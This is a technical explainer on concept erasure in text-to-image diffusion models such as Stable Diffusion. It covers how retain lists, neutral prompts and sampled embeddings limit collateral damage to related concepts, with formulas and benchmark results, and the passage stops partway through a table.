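# Choosing which concepts to protect when erasing others from image generators, and whether unlisted concepts are protected too

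## What is a retain list, and why does erasure need one?

Concept erasure means editing a trained image generator so that it stops producing one thing, the target concept, but still produces everything else as before. The target might be an artist's style, nudity or a cartoon character. A retain list is a set of other concepts or prompts on which the editor constrains the changed model to behave as it did before. Research papers also call it a retain set, preserve set or anchor set. The generators are text-to-image diffusion models, which make pictures from written prompts. Most of the research concerns one of them, Stable Diffusion, whose code and weights anyone can download.

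That openness is a large part of why people edit the weights. Anyone who has the code can switch off a safety filter that runs after generation. Retraining from scratch on cleaned data takes a great deal of computation and works only in part. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered images took 150,000 GPU-hours. On 4,703 test prompts, the filtered model still produced 417 pictures with exposed body parts, compared with 796 from version 1.4.

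Version 1.4 dates from 2022 but is still the usual test model. The experiments in *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (October 2026) run on it, and the scores quoted below come from it too.

### From prompt to picture

A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, set out the design on which Stable Diffusion rests. One network compresses each training image into a much smaller array of numbers, the latent. The training procedure adds a known amount of random noise to the latent, and a second network, the U-Net, learns to predict that noise. Training minimises

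$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\big\|^2$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise, $z_t$ the noisy latent at step $t$, $c$ the text of the prompt in numerical form, and $\epsilon_\theta$ the prediction of a network with weights $\theta$. To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, predicts the noise in it, removes a little, and repeats this some tens of times. A decoder then turns the final latent into an image.

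The prompt reaches the U-Net by way of a text encoder. In Stable Diffusion this is the text half of CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match images with their captions. The encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, its embedding. Layers called cross-attention, spread through the U-Net, then let the text steer the picture. Each of these layers has two matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$, that turn a token embedding $c$ into a key $W_k c$ and a value $W_v c$. Each region of the half-finished picture supplies a third vector, a query. The layer compares the query with every key, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and passes the region a mix of the values in those proportions:

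$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are matrices of the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the length of a key. With the prompt "a garbage truck on a wet street", the query from a region where the truck is forming should closely match the key for "truck", so the region should receive mostly the value for that word.

All the text passes through $W_k$ and $W_v$, so many erasure methods change only those two matrices in each cross-attention layer. But the other layers also encode concepts. Gandikota and colleagues found that when the network generated a car, those layers contributed car-like features whether or not the word "car" was in the prompt. They therefore recommend editing cross-attention to remove a named artist, and the remaining layers to remove nudity, which a prompt can produce without naming it.

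### The erase term and the retain term

Suppose the target is "garbage truck". The method of Gandikota and colleagues, Erased Stable Diffusion or ESD, keeps a frozen copy of the original model with weights $\theta$ and trains a second copy, with weights $\theta'$, so that its noise prediction for "garbage truck" matches

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\big].$$

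The prediction without $c$ is the frozen model's output when it is given no prompt. The bracket is therefore the contribution of the words "garbage truck", and the minus sign steers away from it with strength $\eta$. The formula includes no other concept, which *CRCE* (2025) identifies as the key limitation of ESD. Erasing "garbage truck" this way cut the share of its images that a classifier recognised from 85.4 to 10.4 per cent, and also cut the share for nine other kinds of object from 77.4 to 51.5 per cent.

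ESD trains the model to move away from a concept. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) has the user choose what the model should draw instead, called the replacement concept. After training, a request for Grumpy Cat, a cat famous on the internet, produces an ordinary cat. For "garbage truck", the replacement concept might be "truck" or an empty prompt.

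Replacement and retained concepts are easy to mix up because papers call both "anchors". The replacement concept is what the model will now produce when asked for the target, while a retained concept is one that the model should still produce as before. The same concept can be both. When Kumari's team erased "Grumpy Cat", they used "cat" as the replacement, but they also trained the model on ordinary cat pictures because the erased phrase contains the word "cat" and the edit could have damaged how the model draws cats in general.

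Damage to other concepts depends on the choice of replacement as well as the retain list. *SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten targets, varying only the replacement. Replacements far from the target suppressed it well but did the most damage to other concepts, while those that overlapped with it did less damage but erased it less completely.

Many methods that fine-tune the model, meaning that they adjust its weights in many small training steps, put both demands into one objective. Adapted slightly from Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*, it reads:

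$$\min_{\theta'}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta}(c_*)\|^2}_{\text{erase}}+\lambda\,\underbrace{\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_r)-\epsilon_{\theta}(c_r)\|^2}_{\text{retain}}\Big]$$

Here $c_e$ is the target, $c_*$ is its replacement, and $c_r$ is a concept from the retain list; the formula omits $z_t$ and $t$ for brevity. The erase term shrinks as the edited model's prediction for "garbage truck" approaches the original's prediction for "truck". The retain term starts at zero, because the two models are identical at first, and grows when their predictions for a listed concept, such as "bus", differ. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the retain term counts relative to the erase term; Bui's team used 1. Checking each listed concept requires running both models again, so a longer list takes more computation to cover. Their training runs last 1,000 steps with one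 retained concept per step, so a run can check at most 1,000 concepts, once each.

Closed-form methods skip the training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, treat each cross-attention matrix as the unknown in a least-squares problem and solve it directly, in under a minute. With a regularising term that implementations add, the problem is

$$\min_W \sum_{c_i\in E}\|Wc_i-W^{\text{old}}c_i^*\|^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\|Wc_j-W^{\text{old}}c_j\|^2+\lambda\|W-W^{\text{old}}\|_F^2 .$$

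$W^{\text{old}}$ is the original $W_k$ or $W_v$, and $W$ its edited version. $E$ holds the embeddings $c_i$ of the targets, each paired with the embedding $c_i^*$ of its replacement, and $P$ is the retain list. The first sum sends "garbage truck" to the key or value that "truck" used to have. The second keeps listed concepts where they were. The last term, the sum of the squared changes to all entries of the matrix, discourages change in every direction alike, and $\lambda$ here is its weight. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer:

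$$W=W^{\text{old}}\Big(\sum_E c_i^*c_i^T+\sum_P c_jc_j^T+\lambda I\Big)\Big(\sum_E c_ic_i^T+\sum_P c_jc_j^T+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}$$

Adding $\lambda I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, also ensures that the second bracket has an inverse. Without it, the bracket may not have one if the retain list has fewer entries than the embedding has dimensions. The comparison in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses a weight of 1 for both the erase and retain sums and sets $\lambda$ to 0.5.

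This formula also shows why erasure disturbs bystanders in the first place. Take one target $c$, one replacement $c^*$ and an empty retain list. A line of algebra gives the change in the key or value of any other concept $u$:

$$Wu-W^{\text{old}}u=\frac{c\cdot u}{\|c\|^2+\lambda}\;W^{\text{old}}(c^*-c)$$

Erasing a target also moves every other concept whose embedding overlaps with the target's. Each concept moves in the same direction as the target or in the opposite direction, by an amount proportional to the overlap $c\cdot u$. If the embedding of "bus" overlaps heavily with that of "garbage truck", erasing "garbage truck" also moves "bus", and adding "bus" to the retain list $P$ counteracts that movement.

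Least squares compromises between erasing the target concepts and preserving the retained ones. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this leaves some error on the retained concepts. Its method instead restricts the edit to the null space of the retain list, the directions in which no listed concept has any component.

Not every erasure without a list does visible harm. Gandikota and colleagues erased "garbage truck" by the closed-form method with no listed concepts, and classifier accuracy on the same nine other objects was 78.7 per cent, slightly above the original 77.4. But hardly any of those nine, which include golf balls, French horns and a breed of spaniel, could be confused with a garbage truck.

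### Everything except the target

In principle, a retain list should contain every concept that isn't being erased. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) defines the set to preserve as $\mathcal{C}\setminus\mathcal{E}$, where $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of all concepts and $\mathcal{E}$ is the set to erase. $\mathcal{E}$ includes variants of the target, so "small red garbage truck" must be erased, while the broader "truck" must be preserved.

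The set of concepts that erasure should leave intact is too large to list. CLIP's vocabulary alone has 49,408 tokens, though some are meaningless fragments, and concepts can also be combined. Saha and colleagues built 5,056 distinct prompts from just 79 everyday objects, three sizes, three colours and three materials. Bui and colleagues call training on all the remaining concepts "excessively expensive".

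Every method with a retain term therefore protects a stand-in. The simplest is a neutral prompt, such as an empty string or "a photo", or a batch of random captions, in the hope that if the model's behavior on these stays the same, it will stay the same elsewhere. Other methods protect concepts similar to the target. Gandikota and colleagues, for instance, protected hundreds of artists while erasing others. Zhang and colleagues use a language model to propose the concepts to protect. Bui and colleagues and Li and colleagues both search automatically for the concepts that the erasure would disturb most, and protect those.

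### How researchers measure what survives

Four measures recur in this literature, and they are sensitive to different kinds of loss.

**CLIP score** measures how well an image fits a text. It is the cosine of the angle between the vectors that CLIP's two encoders produce for the image and the text (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021, *CLIPScore*). In practice the cosine runs from about 0 to 0.4, and erasure papers often multiply it by 100. A good erasure gives a low score for the target and leaves other scores unchanged. Absolute scores are of little use for comparing papers. For the same unedited model on captions from the same collection, the ESD paper reports 0.1592 and the Unified Concept Editing paper reports 31.32. Bui and colleagues say the score is less reliable for nudity because CLIP's training data excluded such images.

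**FID**, the Fréchet Inception distance, compares two whole collections of images. A recognition network converts every image into a list of features, and FID is the distance between the two collections' feature statistics (their means and covariances). Lower means more alike. It takes no account of prompts, and it depends heavily on the collection chosen for comparison, as the results of Gandikota and colleagues for models with "nudity" erased illustrate:

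| Model | FID against real photographs | FID against the original model's images | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion | 14.49 | – | 31.32 |
| ESD, layers other than cross-attention | 14.16 | 3.73 | 30.45 |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 14.45 | 2.33 | 30.81 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 14.84 | 1.82 | 31.26 |

The first ESD variant looks best when the comparison is with real photographs, better even than the unedited model. The ranking of the three edits reverses when the comparison is with the original model's own output. The second comparison is more relevant to a retain list, because the list is meant to keep the model as it was.

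**Classifier accuracy** is the most concrete of the four. Gandikota and colleagues generated 500 images for each of ten object classes with the prompt "an image of a [class name]" and counted how often ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, gave the right class as its top guess. These scores are meaningful only when compared with the unedited model's, which is just 15.6 per cent for "cassette player". The method also works only for things some classifier can recognise, and Bui and colleagues point out that no classifier covers everything a generator can draw.

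**Scores on COCO captions** are CLIP scores or FID computed on prompts from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, often using 30,000 captions. Papers present them as evidence that general ability survives erasure, but they can change little even when a model loses specific concepts. When Gandikota and colleagues erased all ten object classes at once, classifier accuracy on those classes fell to 4.0 per cent, yet the CLIP score on COCO captions fell only from 31.32 to 31.02. Damage to a few neighbouring concepts can therefore also leave the score almost unchanged.

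Some newer papers therefore test related concepts separately. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) tests, for example, whether "camera" is preserved when "gun" is erased. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* gives one preservation score for concepts from the target's domain and another for general prompts. For nudity, it gives only the general score because no standard set of comparable concepts exists.

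## Which other concepts does an erasure damage?

Anyone drawing up a retain list has to guess which concepts the erasure would otherwise harm. For closed-form edits, the overlap between embeddings partly predicts this, but it doesn't predict how far a key can move before the image visibly changes, and it doesn't cover fine-tuning. Most of what researchers know comes from erasing one concept and testing many others.

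### The sensitivity spectrum

In 2024 Bui and colleagues erased "nudity" from one copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and "garbage truck" from another. For each concept $c$ that they wanted to check, they generated 200 images with the original model and 200 with the edited one, starting both from the same random noise. They then computed the average fall in CLIP score:

$$\delta(c)=\frac{1}{200}\sum_{i=1}^{200}\big[S_i^{\text{original}}(c)-S_i^{\text{edited}}(c)\big]$$

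Here $S_i(c)$ is the score of the $i$-th picture, and a large $\delta(c)$ means that the model has become worse at drawing $c$.

Erasing "nudity" damaged "women", "men" and "person" but barely affected "bamboo" or "garbage truck". Erasing "garbage truck" damaged "boat", "car" and "bus" but barely affected "women". A retain list that suits one of these targets would therefore be nearly useless for the other.

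After erasing "nudity", the team also compared the original and edited models' outputs for every token in the CLIP vocabulary. The similarity varied widely from token to token. Neutral prompts such as "a photo" fell in the middle of the range and were less sensitive than "women" or "men". Neutral prompts are therefore a poor early test for damage, because the most sensitive concepts will have changed a lot before a neutral prompt's pictures change noticeably. But the range includes the vocabulary's meaningless fragments, so a typical real concept may not fall in the middle.

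### Damage is mostly local

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, mapped the damage more systematically. They treated concepts as points in a graph and gave each ordered pair a weight:

$$\Delta(e,c)=G_0(c)-G_e(c)$$

$G_0(c)$ is the share of 500 pictures of $c$ from the original model for which the top five predictions of the classifier ResNet-50 include the right class, and $G_e(c)$ is the same share after $e$ is erased. The weight is therefore the damage that erasing $e$ does to $c$.

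The graph has 25 concepts in five groups: dogs, vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment. Each group has one central concept and four others that the classifier tended to predict for pictures of the central one. For example, the classifier's top ten predictions included "Clumber spaniel" for 315 of 500 pictures of an English springer, and "Border collie" for 39.

When the team erased "English springer", using an empty prompt as the replacement, recognisable springers disappeared entirely. Scores for the other four breeds fell sharply, while nearly everything outside the dog group stayed the same. Erasing other targets gave the same pattern, which the paper calls locality, meaning that an erasure strongly affects only a few related concepts. Locality also held with seven different replacements and on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Erasing "Taylor Swift", "Van Gogh", "gun" or "nudity" also had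 little effect on the 25 concepts. This is consistent with the earlier finding about "women", since none of the 25 is a person.

Two exceptions, "bell cote" (a small structure on a roof that holds bells) and "oboe", got worse no matter which concept the team erased. The original model already drew both poorly. The classifier recognised them in only about 60 to 80 per cent of pictures, compared with nearly 100 per cent for the others. One failed "oboe" picture shows a man and no instrument. The model probably represents these concepts so weakly that a change too small to spoil its pictures of a school bus is enough to spoil them. On version 2.1 the two fragile concepts were "bell cote" and "projector", which suggests that fragility depends on the model as well as the concept.

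A list built on similarity to the target will miss damage to unrelated concepts, because someone erasing Taylor Swift is unlikely to think of protecting oboes. An editor could instead test beforehand which concepts the model can barely draw, and protect those whatever the target. But a model probably draws many rare things badly, so that list could be very long.

Similarity can be a poor guide to damage even among ordinary neighbours. Bui and colleagues found that erasing one concept may damage a second more than erasing the second damages the first. The cosine similarity between two embeddings is the same in both directions, so it cannot capture this asymmetry.

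Similarity between CLIP embeddings can miss concepts that one would expect an erasure to damage. The 2024 paper by Bui and colleagues lists the 50 of 3,000 common English words whose CLIP embeddings are closest to that of "nudity". The list includes "naked", "skin" and "body", along with "second", "from" and "today". It omits "woman", "man" and "person", although the sensitivity study found that erasing nudity damages those concepts. The corresponding list for "garbage truck" includes "bus" and "divorce" but neither "car" nor "boat".

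The overlap between concepts' activations inside the image generator may be a better predictor of damage. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) estimates an entanglement coefficient for each target, which is the share of its activation region that overlaps with those of other concepts. Four kinds of animal scored between 0.77 and 0.89, while "castle" scored 0.27, even though its neighbours are also related to it in meaning. The paper reports that erasing concepts with high coefficients causes more damage, as its theory predicts. However, the sample is only five concepts, and the estimates come from one layer of the network.

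### Four kinds of neighbour

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended*, looked at the neighbours themselves. Their benchmark, EraseBench, contains over 100 concepts and sorts the pairs of target and neighbour by four relations:

- **Visual similarity.** The targets are ten animals, such as "cat", whose neighbours are the tiger, cheetah, lynx and panther.
- **Artistic style.** Erasing Van Gogh should leave Cézanne and Émile Bernard intact.
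- **Subset and superset.** Despite the name, most of these pairs are members of one category, such as goldfish and guppy or latte and espresso.
- **Binomial pairs.** These are things that people name together, such as sun and moon or lock and key.

A language model generated many of EraseBench's neighbouring concepts, and people then checked them and removed any that image generators consistently failed to draw. This makes the scores less noisy, but it also excludes the weakly drawn concepts that every erasure damaged in the concept graph, so EraseBench probably understates how far damage can spread.

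The team tested five methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. ESD and Unified Concept Editing (UCE) are the fine-tuning and closed-form methods described earlier. Receler inserts small "eraser" layers after the cross-attention layers and trains them against prompts designed to bring the target back. *MACE* (2024) trains a small add-on module for each target and merges the modules in closed form. AdvUnlearn alternates between erasing the target and searching for prompts that bring it back. The team kept each method's default retain list, such as COCO captions for AdvUnlearn.

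The team used more than ten prompts for each concept and generated ten pictures per prompt. They then used CLIP as a classifier to check whether each picture showed the concept. The table gives the percentage that did. Lower is better in the first column of numbers, and higher is better in the rest.

| Method | Erased animals | Their lookalikes | Artists similar to an erased one | Partners in binomial pairs |
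|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.5 | 85.0 | 69.0 | 88.5 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 40.3 | 70.6 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 61.0 | 86.1 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 22.8 | 57.5 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 49.2 | 70.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 27.4 | 64.6 |

For the subset-superset pairs, accuracy on neighbours fell from 92.1 per cent to 66.9 with MACE, 60.1 with AdvUnlearn and 36.7 with Receler. The damage was especially bad for artists, where AdvUnlearn and Receler each lost more than half of the recognisable pictures in styles close to the erased one.

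UCE appears to damage other concepts by far the least, but it also erased the target animals least. After UCE, CLIP still recognised the target in 41.8 per cent of images, and recognised variants such as "kitten", which should also disappear, in 68.3 per cent. The figures for Receler were 8.1 and 20 per cent. A method that leaves much of "cat" intact can be expected to do little damage to "tiger".

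Erasure strength doesn't fully explain the damage, though. Receler erased the animals far more thoroughly than ESD did but harmed their lookalikes no more. On artists, UCE and MACE suppressed the named target almost equally, leaving 21.1 and 20.2 per cent, yet UCE kept more of the similar artists. The two erasures weren't quite equal, however, because MACE was better at suppressing the target's style when a prompt described it without naming the artist.

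The averages also hide large differences between neighbours. When Amara and colleagues erased "goat" with UCE, the share of images with recognisable sheep fell from 99 to 37 per cent, while the share for ibexes fell only from 46 to 40. With AdvUnlearn, sheep fell only to 95 per cent, but ibexes fell to 14. A retain list that suits one method may therefore protect the wrong animal under another. Houses and hot-air balloons stayed at 100 per cent under all five methods, as expected if damage is local. But the original model always drew both successfully, so they may be too robust to show mild damage.

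Figures for single concepts need careful interpretation. CLIP recognised seals in 53 per cent of the original model's pictures, and in 67 to 74 per cent after attempts to erase seals with ESD, UCE and MACE.

Erasure can also lower the quality of pictures that remain recognisable. The team scored visible flaws with a model trained on human ratings, where higher scores mean fewer flaws. Erasing "cat" lowered the score from 87.7 to 72.4 with UCE, 73.5 with MACE and 74.6 with AdvUnlearn. By this measure UCE did as much harm as the others, although it had kept most lookalikes recognisable. The flaws included misaligned body parts, cropped animals and a general loss of sharpness.

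Human judgments agreed with the automatic flaw scores, though the groups were small. Eleven participants from the researchers' institution each compared 50 pairs of pictures of concepts that the erasure should have spared, with one picture from the original model and one from a model edited with UCE. They preferred the original for overall quality and for having fewer distortions, but their preference was closer to neutral on how well the picture matched its label. Nine other participants compared AdvUnlearn with the original in the same way and mostly preferred the original on all three questions.

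*EMMA* (2025), a benchmark that covers five methods and five domains, also reports that the methods fail on things that resemble the target. It found that some methods amplified gender and ethnicity bias, which counting recognisable objects would not detect. For example, an edited model could still draw a recognisable doctor every time but draw fewer of the doctors as women.

### How close is too close?

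If damage is local, it is useful to know how far from the target it extends. Saha and colleagues measured this for six methods, using their prompts built from everyday objects, sizes, colours and materials. They plotted accuracy on the preserved prompts against two measures of distance from the target: the similarity of the CLIP embeddings, and the number of adjectives added, deleted or swapped to turn one prompt into the other. By both measures, erasure did the most damage to the concepts nearest the target.

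In their "cup" example, four methods each reduced recognisable cups from 92 per cent to under 10, but also reduced recognisable wine glasses from 91 per cent to between 41 and 47. Saucers were affected much less when Amara and colleagues erased "cup", falling from 87 per cent to between 68 and 80, depending on the method. The two tests used different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that erasing a concept may do more damage to concepts with a similar function and shape than to those commonly paired with it.

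In the same benchmark, average accuracy on the concepts that should have survived fell from 92 per cent to 67 with UCE and to between 53 and 58 with the other five methods. Results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 were similar. Most objects in the benchmark are very different from any given target, so these averages are hard to reconcile with the concept graph, in which most unrelated concepts were unharmed.

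The wording of the prompts may be part of the reason. Of the 64 prompts for each object, 63 contain adjectives, and the same nine adjectives recur with every object, so prompts about unrelated things still overlap. The concept graph used bare names and a lenient test, in which a picture passed if the right class was among five guesses. Locality therefore seems safest to claim for simple prompts about things the model draws well.

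The supplement to *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models*, a paper that introduces a method called FADE, gives rough thresholds. It compares methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the neighbours grow more similar to the target, with CLIP again supplying the similarity:

| Method | Similarity at which neighbours suffer badly |
|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not, which suppresses attention to the target | 78% |
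| ESD | 78% |
| Receler | 80% |
| SPM, which adds small adapters to the network | above 90% |

FADE kept high accuracy even on concepts very similar to the erased one, but it used a retain list of the five nearest classes, so its result doesn't measure damage to unprotected concepts.

The thresholds describe averages, and a single close neighbour can be damaged much more. After ESD, Forget-Me-Not or Receler erased "Welsh springer spaniel", the classifier recognised none of the English springers the model drew, compared with 90 per cent for the original model. With SPM, it recognised 24 per cent of them, but also 42 per cent of the Welsh springers that were meant to be erased. For the Sussex spaniel, a less similar breed, the figure was 61 per cent with ESD and 89 per cent with SPM. A list of protected concepts that is adequate for SPM could therefore be far too short for ESD. Similarity percentages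 also depend on which CLIP model produces them, so 78 per cent may not be the right cut-off with another model.

### A catalogue of relations

Most of the damage described so far affects concepts that share the target's appearance, category or style, or that are commonly paired with it. Erasure also damages concepts related to the target in ways that have little to do with what it looks like.

Erasing a concept can damage another whose name contains the same word. When *MACE* tested the erasure of 100 celebrities, including Bill Clinton, the actor Bill Murray was hard to preserve because he shares Clinton's first name. Both prompts contain the token "Bill", so an edit that changes how cross-attention treats that token can affect images of both men. A protection list of politicians similar to Clinton would not include Murray.

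Erasing a concept can also cause a model to produce images of the literal words in a related concept's name. In the FADE supplement, after methods such as ESD and Receler erased "blanket flower", a prompt for "Black-eyed Susan flower" produced a girl with a black eye, and "Sweet William flower" produced a man. After bird erasures, "cliff swallow" and "tree swallow" produced cliffs and trees. These names share at most the category word with the target's name. The erasure probably damaged what the model had learned about related flowers or birds, so the ordinary meanings of the words determined the image. Plants and animals with such names may therefore be worth adding to the protected list when an editor erases one of their relatives.

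Erasing a concept can also damage others that share an attribute with it, such as color. With every method Saha and colleagues tested, erasing "blue couch" left the model unable to draw a blue chair, and erasing "green broccoli" left it unable to draw a green handbag. Shared attributes don't explain all the damage, since erasing "large bed" spoiled "red clock".

An attribute can also move to the wrong object. After "bench" was erased, a model asked for a wooden bench and a bird drew a wooden bird, an error that testing "bird" alone would not reveal. When prompts named the target with an attribute and then a second object, the attribute appeared on the second object in 35 per cent of the original model's pictures and in 52 to 61 per cent after erasure.

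The last relation is co-occurrence. Pictures of nudity nearly always contain a person, so a method that learns from them may not separate the two concepts. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes the poor result of one method, SalUn, to this problem. SalUn learns from unsafe images and came to associate the entire human body with nudity, so it also damaged harmless features of the body. Methods that changed only the textual representation of nudity avoided the problem.

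Co-occurring concepts are easy to overlook because they needn't look like the target or have a similar text embedding. Some newer methods search for them automatically. EraseBench barely tests them. For example, its neighbour for "nudity" is the Venus de Milo statue, though most people would care more about losing "woman" and "person".

The table lists each relation with a way to look for candidates.

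| Relation to the target | Erased | Harmed | How to look for candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar appearance | cat | lynx, tiger | compare generated pictures |
| Same category | Welsh springer spaniel | English springer | use a taxonomy |
| Similar artistic style | Claude Monet | Camille Pissarro | use lists of artists by movement |
| Familiar pair | lock | key | use common phrases |
| Shared word in a name | Bill Clinton | Bill Murray | search names for the target's words |
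| Shared attribute | blue couch | blue chair | combine the target's adjectives with other objects |
| Co-occurrence | nudity | women, person | check what else appears in pictures of the target |
| None: the model draws the concept poorly | anything | bell cote, oboe | test the model before editing |

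## Do neutral prompts and random captions protect enough?

The retain lists that are easiest to build are the same for every target, whether it is a garbage truck or Van Gogh. They contain an empty prompt, the words "a photo", a batch of everyday captions or a random sample of embeddings. Most of the damage from erasure is to concepts close to the target, so these lists should protect distant concepts better than close ones. If erasure damaged all concepts about equally, such a sample would represent the unlisted ones well.

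### What an empty prompt holds in place

One good reason to protect the empty prompt is that an edit that changes the model's response to it changes every picture. At each denoising step, Stable Diffusion normally makes one noise prediction with the user's prompt and one with an empty prompt, then exaggerates the difference between them, a technique called classifier-free guidance.

SPEED, the null-space method of Li and colleagues, requires the edit to leave the empty prompt and the marker that begins every prompt unchanged. This helped only a little in their test, which erased Van Gogh and used FID to measure how far pictures in the styles of Picasso, Monet, Gauguin and Caravaggio had moved from the original model's. The constraint lowered the average FID from 50.43 to 48.17. Narrowing the list of protected artists to those the erasure would disturb most then lowered it to 38.02.

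The algebra of closed-form editing suggests why the empty prompt does so little. Let $n$ be the embedding of a neutral prompt, and suppose the edit must leave its key or value unchanged. With one target $c$ and one replacement $c^*$, any other concept $u$ then shifts by

$$Wu-W^{\text{old}}u=\frac{c\cdot u-(c\cdot n)(n\cdot u)/\|n\|^2}{\|c\|^2-(c\cdot n)^2/\|n\|^2+\lambda}\;W^{\text{old}}(c^*-c).$$

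Protecting $n$ cancels only the part of the overlap between $u$ and the target that lies along $n$. That part isn't negligible, because CLIP embeddings of different phrases overlap a lot. Bui and colleagues measured similarities of 0.48 to 0.55 between "a photo" and eight body parts.

As a rough illustration, suppose every embedding has length 1, $\lambda$ is zero, and the neutral prompt has a similarity of 0.5 to everything. Suppose also that an unrelated concept has a similarity of 0.5 to the target, and a close neighbour 0.9. Without protection, the unrelated concept moves half as far as the target does, and the neighbour moves 90 per cent as far. Protecting the neutral prompt reduces these figures to 33 and 87 per cent, which removes a third of the unrelated concept's shift but almost none of the neighbour's.

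Fine-tuning a model to erase a concept affects neutral prompts less than it affects related concepts. A retain term computed on neutral prompts can therefore stay close to zero while the model gets worse at generating related concepts such as "women" or "bus".

### "Road" against an empty prompt

Bui and colleagues also compared protected concepts one at a time. While erasing "garbage truck" from Stable Diffusion 1.4, they protected an empty prompt, "lexus", "road", or whichever concept an automatic search found most sensitive at that point in training. They measured how much the CLIP scores of other concepts fell. Protecting "road" preserved the other concepts better than protecting the empty prompt, and the automatic choice did best. When they erased "nudity", protecting "person" worked much better than protecting a neutral prompt.

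The paper shows these results in charts without stating the size of the differences, and it covers only two targets. Besides relevance, the automatic search had the advantage that it could protect a different concept at every step, while each fixed list had only one entry. Comparing "road" with the empty prompt is fairer because both are single fixed entries. A road isn't a vehicle, so protecting "road" probably works because roads appear in the same pictures as trucks.

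Neutral prompts are also poor at distinguishing concepts to keep from concepts to erase. Bui and colleagues list the CLIP similarity of "a photo" as 0.547 to "feet" and 0.517 to "female breast". For "person", the similarities are 0.566 and 0.491. Protecting "person" should therefore favour the harmless body part by a wider margin than protecting "a photo" would.

### Captions and object names

A batch of captions is far more varied than one neutral prompt. *MACE* uses COCO captions by default to estimate the general knowledge that an edit should preserve. The captions enter its closed-form steps only as sums of matrices, so an editor can compute these sums once and reuse them for every target.

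MACE protects only COCO captions when it erases nudity. For celebrities and artists, it adds a list of other celebrities or artists to keep. When it erases common objects, it drops the COCO captions because they mention objects being erased, such as cats, dogs and airplanes, and protecting them would work against the erasure. Instead, it penalises every change to the matrices equally.

AdvUnlearn handles this overlap by filtering. In *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) take object class names from COCO or from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They put each name into the prompt "a photo of [object]" rather than using full captions, and they use a language model to remove names related to the target. Lists from COCO gave better erasure than lists from ImageNet, with a small loss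 in image quality.

Removing the target from a random list is easier than getting its neighbours into one. Suppose that a share $p$ of all captions mentions a particular neighbour. The chance that $N$ random captions include at least one mention is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If one caption in 10,000 mentions the neighbour, a training run of 1,000 steps with one caption per step has a 9.5 per cent chance of including such a caption. The chance reaches 50 per cent after about 6,900 steps. If only one caption in 100,000 mentions the neighbour, the chance in 1,000 steps is 1 per cent.

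These frequencies are assumed, but low ones are plausible for rare targets. Someone describing an everyday photograph will usually write "dog" rather than "English springer", and has little reason to name a painter. A single mention would also affect only one step of the run. Closed-form methods can include every caption at once, but a neighbour that appears in one caption in 10,000 still contributes very little to the sum. Captions about dogs in general may protect the springer indirectly, though erasing a closely related breed could damage the features that distinguish springers from other dogs.

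### Sampling the embedding space

Another way to get variety is to skip written prompts and sample embeddings. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, argue that a few thousand hand-written prompts are too limited and possibly biased to represent everything a model can draw. Their method, SPM, trains a small adapter to erase the target and checks it against sampled embeddings. It draws an embedding $c$ with probability

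$$P(c)\propto\left(1-\frac{|c\cdot c_{\text{tar}}|}{\|c\|\,\|c_{\text{tar}}\|}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $c_{\text{tar}}$ is the target and the fraction is the size of the cosine similarity between the two. The exponent $\alpha$ controls how strongly the sampling avoids the target's surroundings. By default it is 1, and SPM draws four embeddings at each of 3,000 steps, or 12,000 in all.

The sampling gives less protection to concepts near the target so that its synonyms are erased too. An embedding with a similarity of 0.5 to the target gets a weight of 0.5, while one with a similarity of 0.9 gets 0.1. But similarity alone doesn't distinguish synonyms from neighbours that should survive. The supplement to *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* gives a similarity of 0.89 between "Batman" and "Superman", so Superman would get little protection when Batman is the target. The supplement also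 lists Minnie Mouse as a failure case because her pictures change when SPM erases Mickey, though it adds that people may disagree about whether she should survive.

Even so, the sampling reduces damage considerably. The supplement compares erasing Mickey with and without the sampling, and the table gives FID against the original model's pictures.

| Concept | No protection | Sampled embeddings protected |
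|---|---|---|
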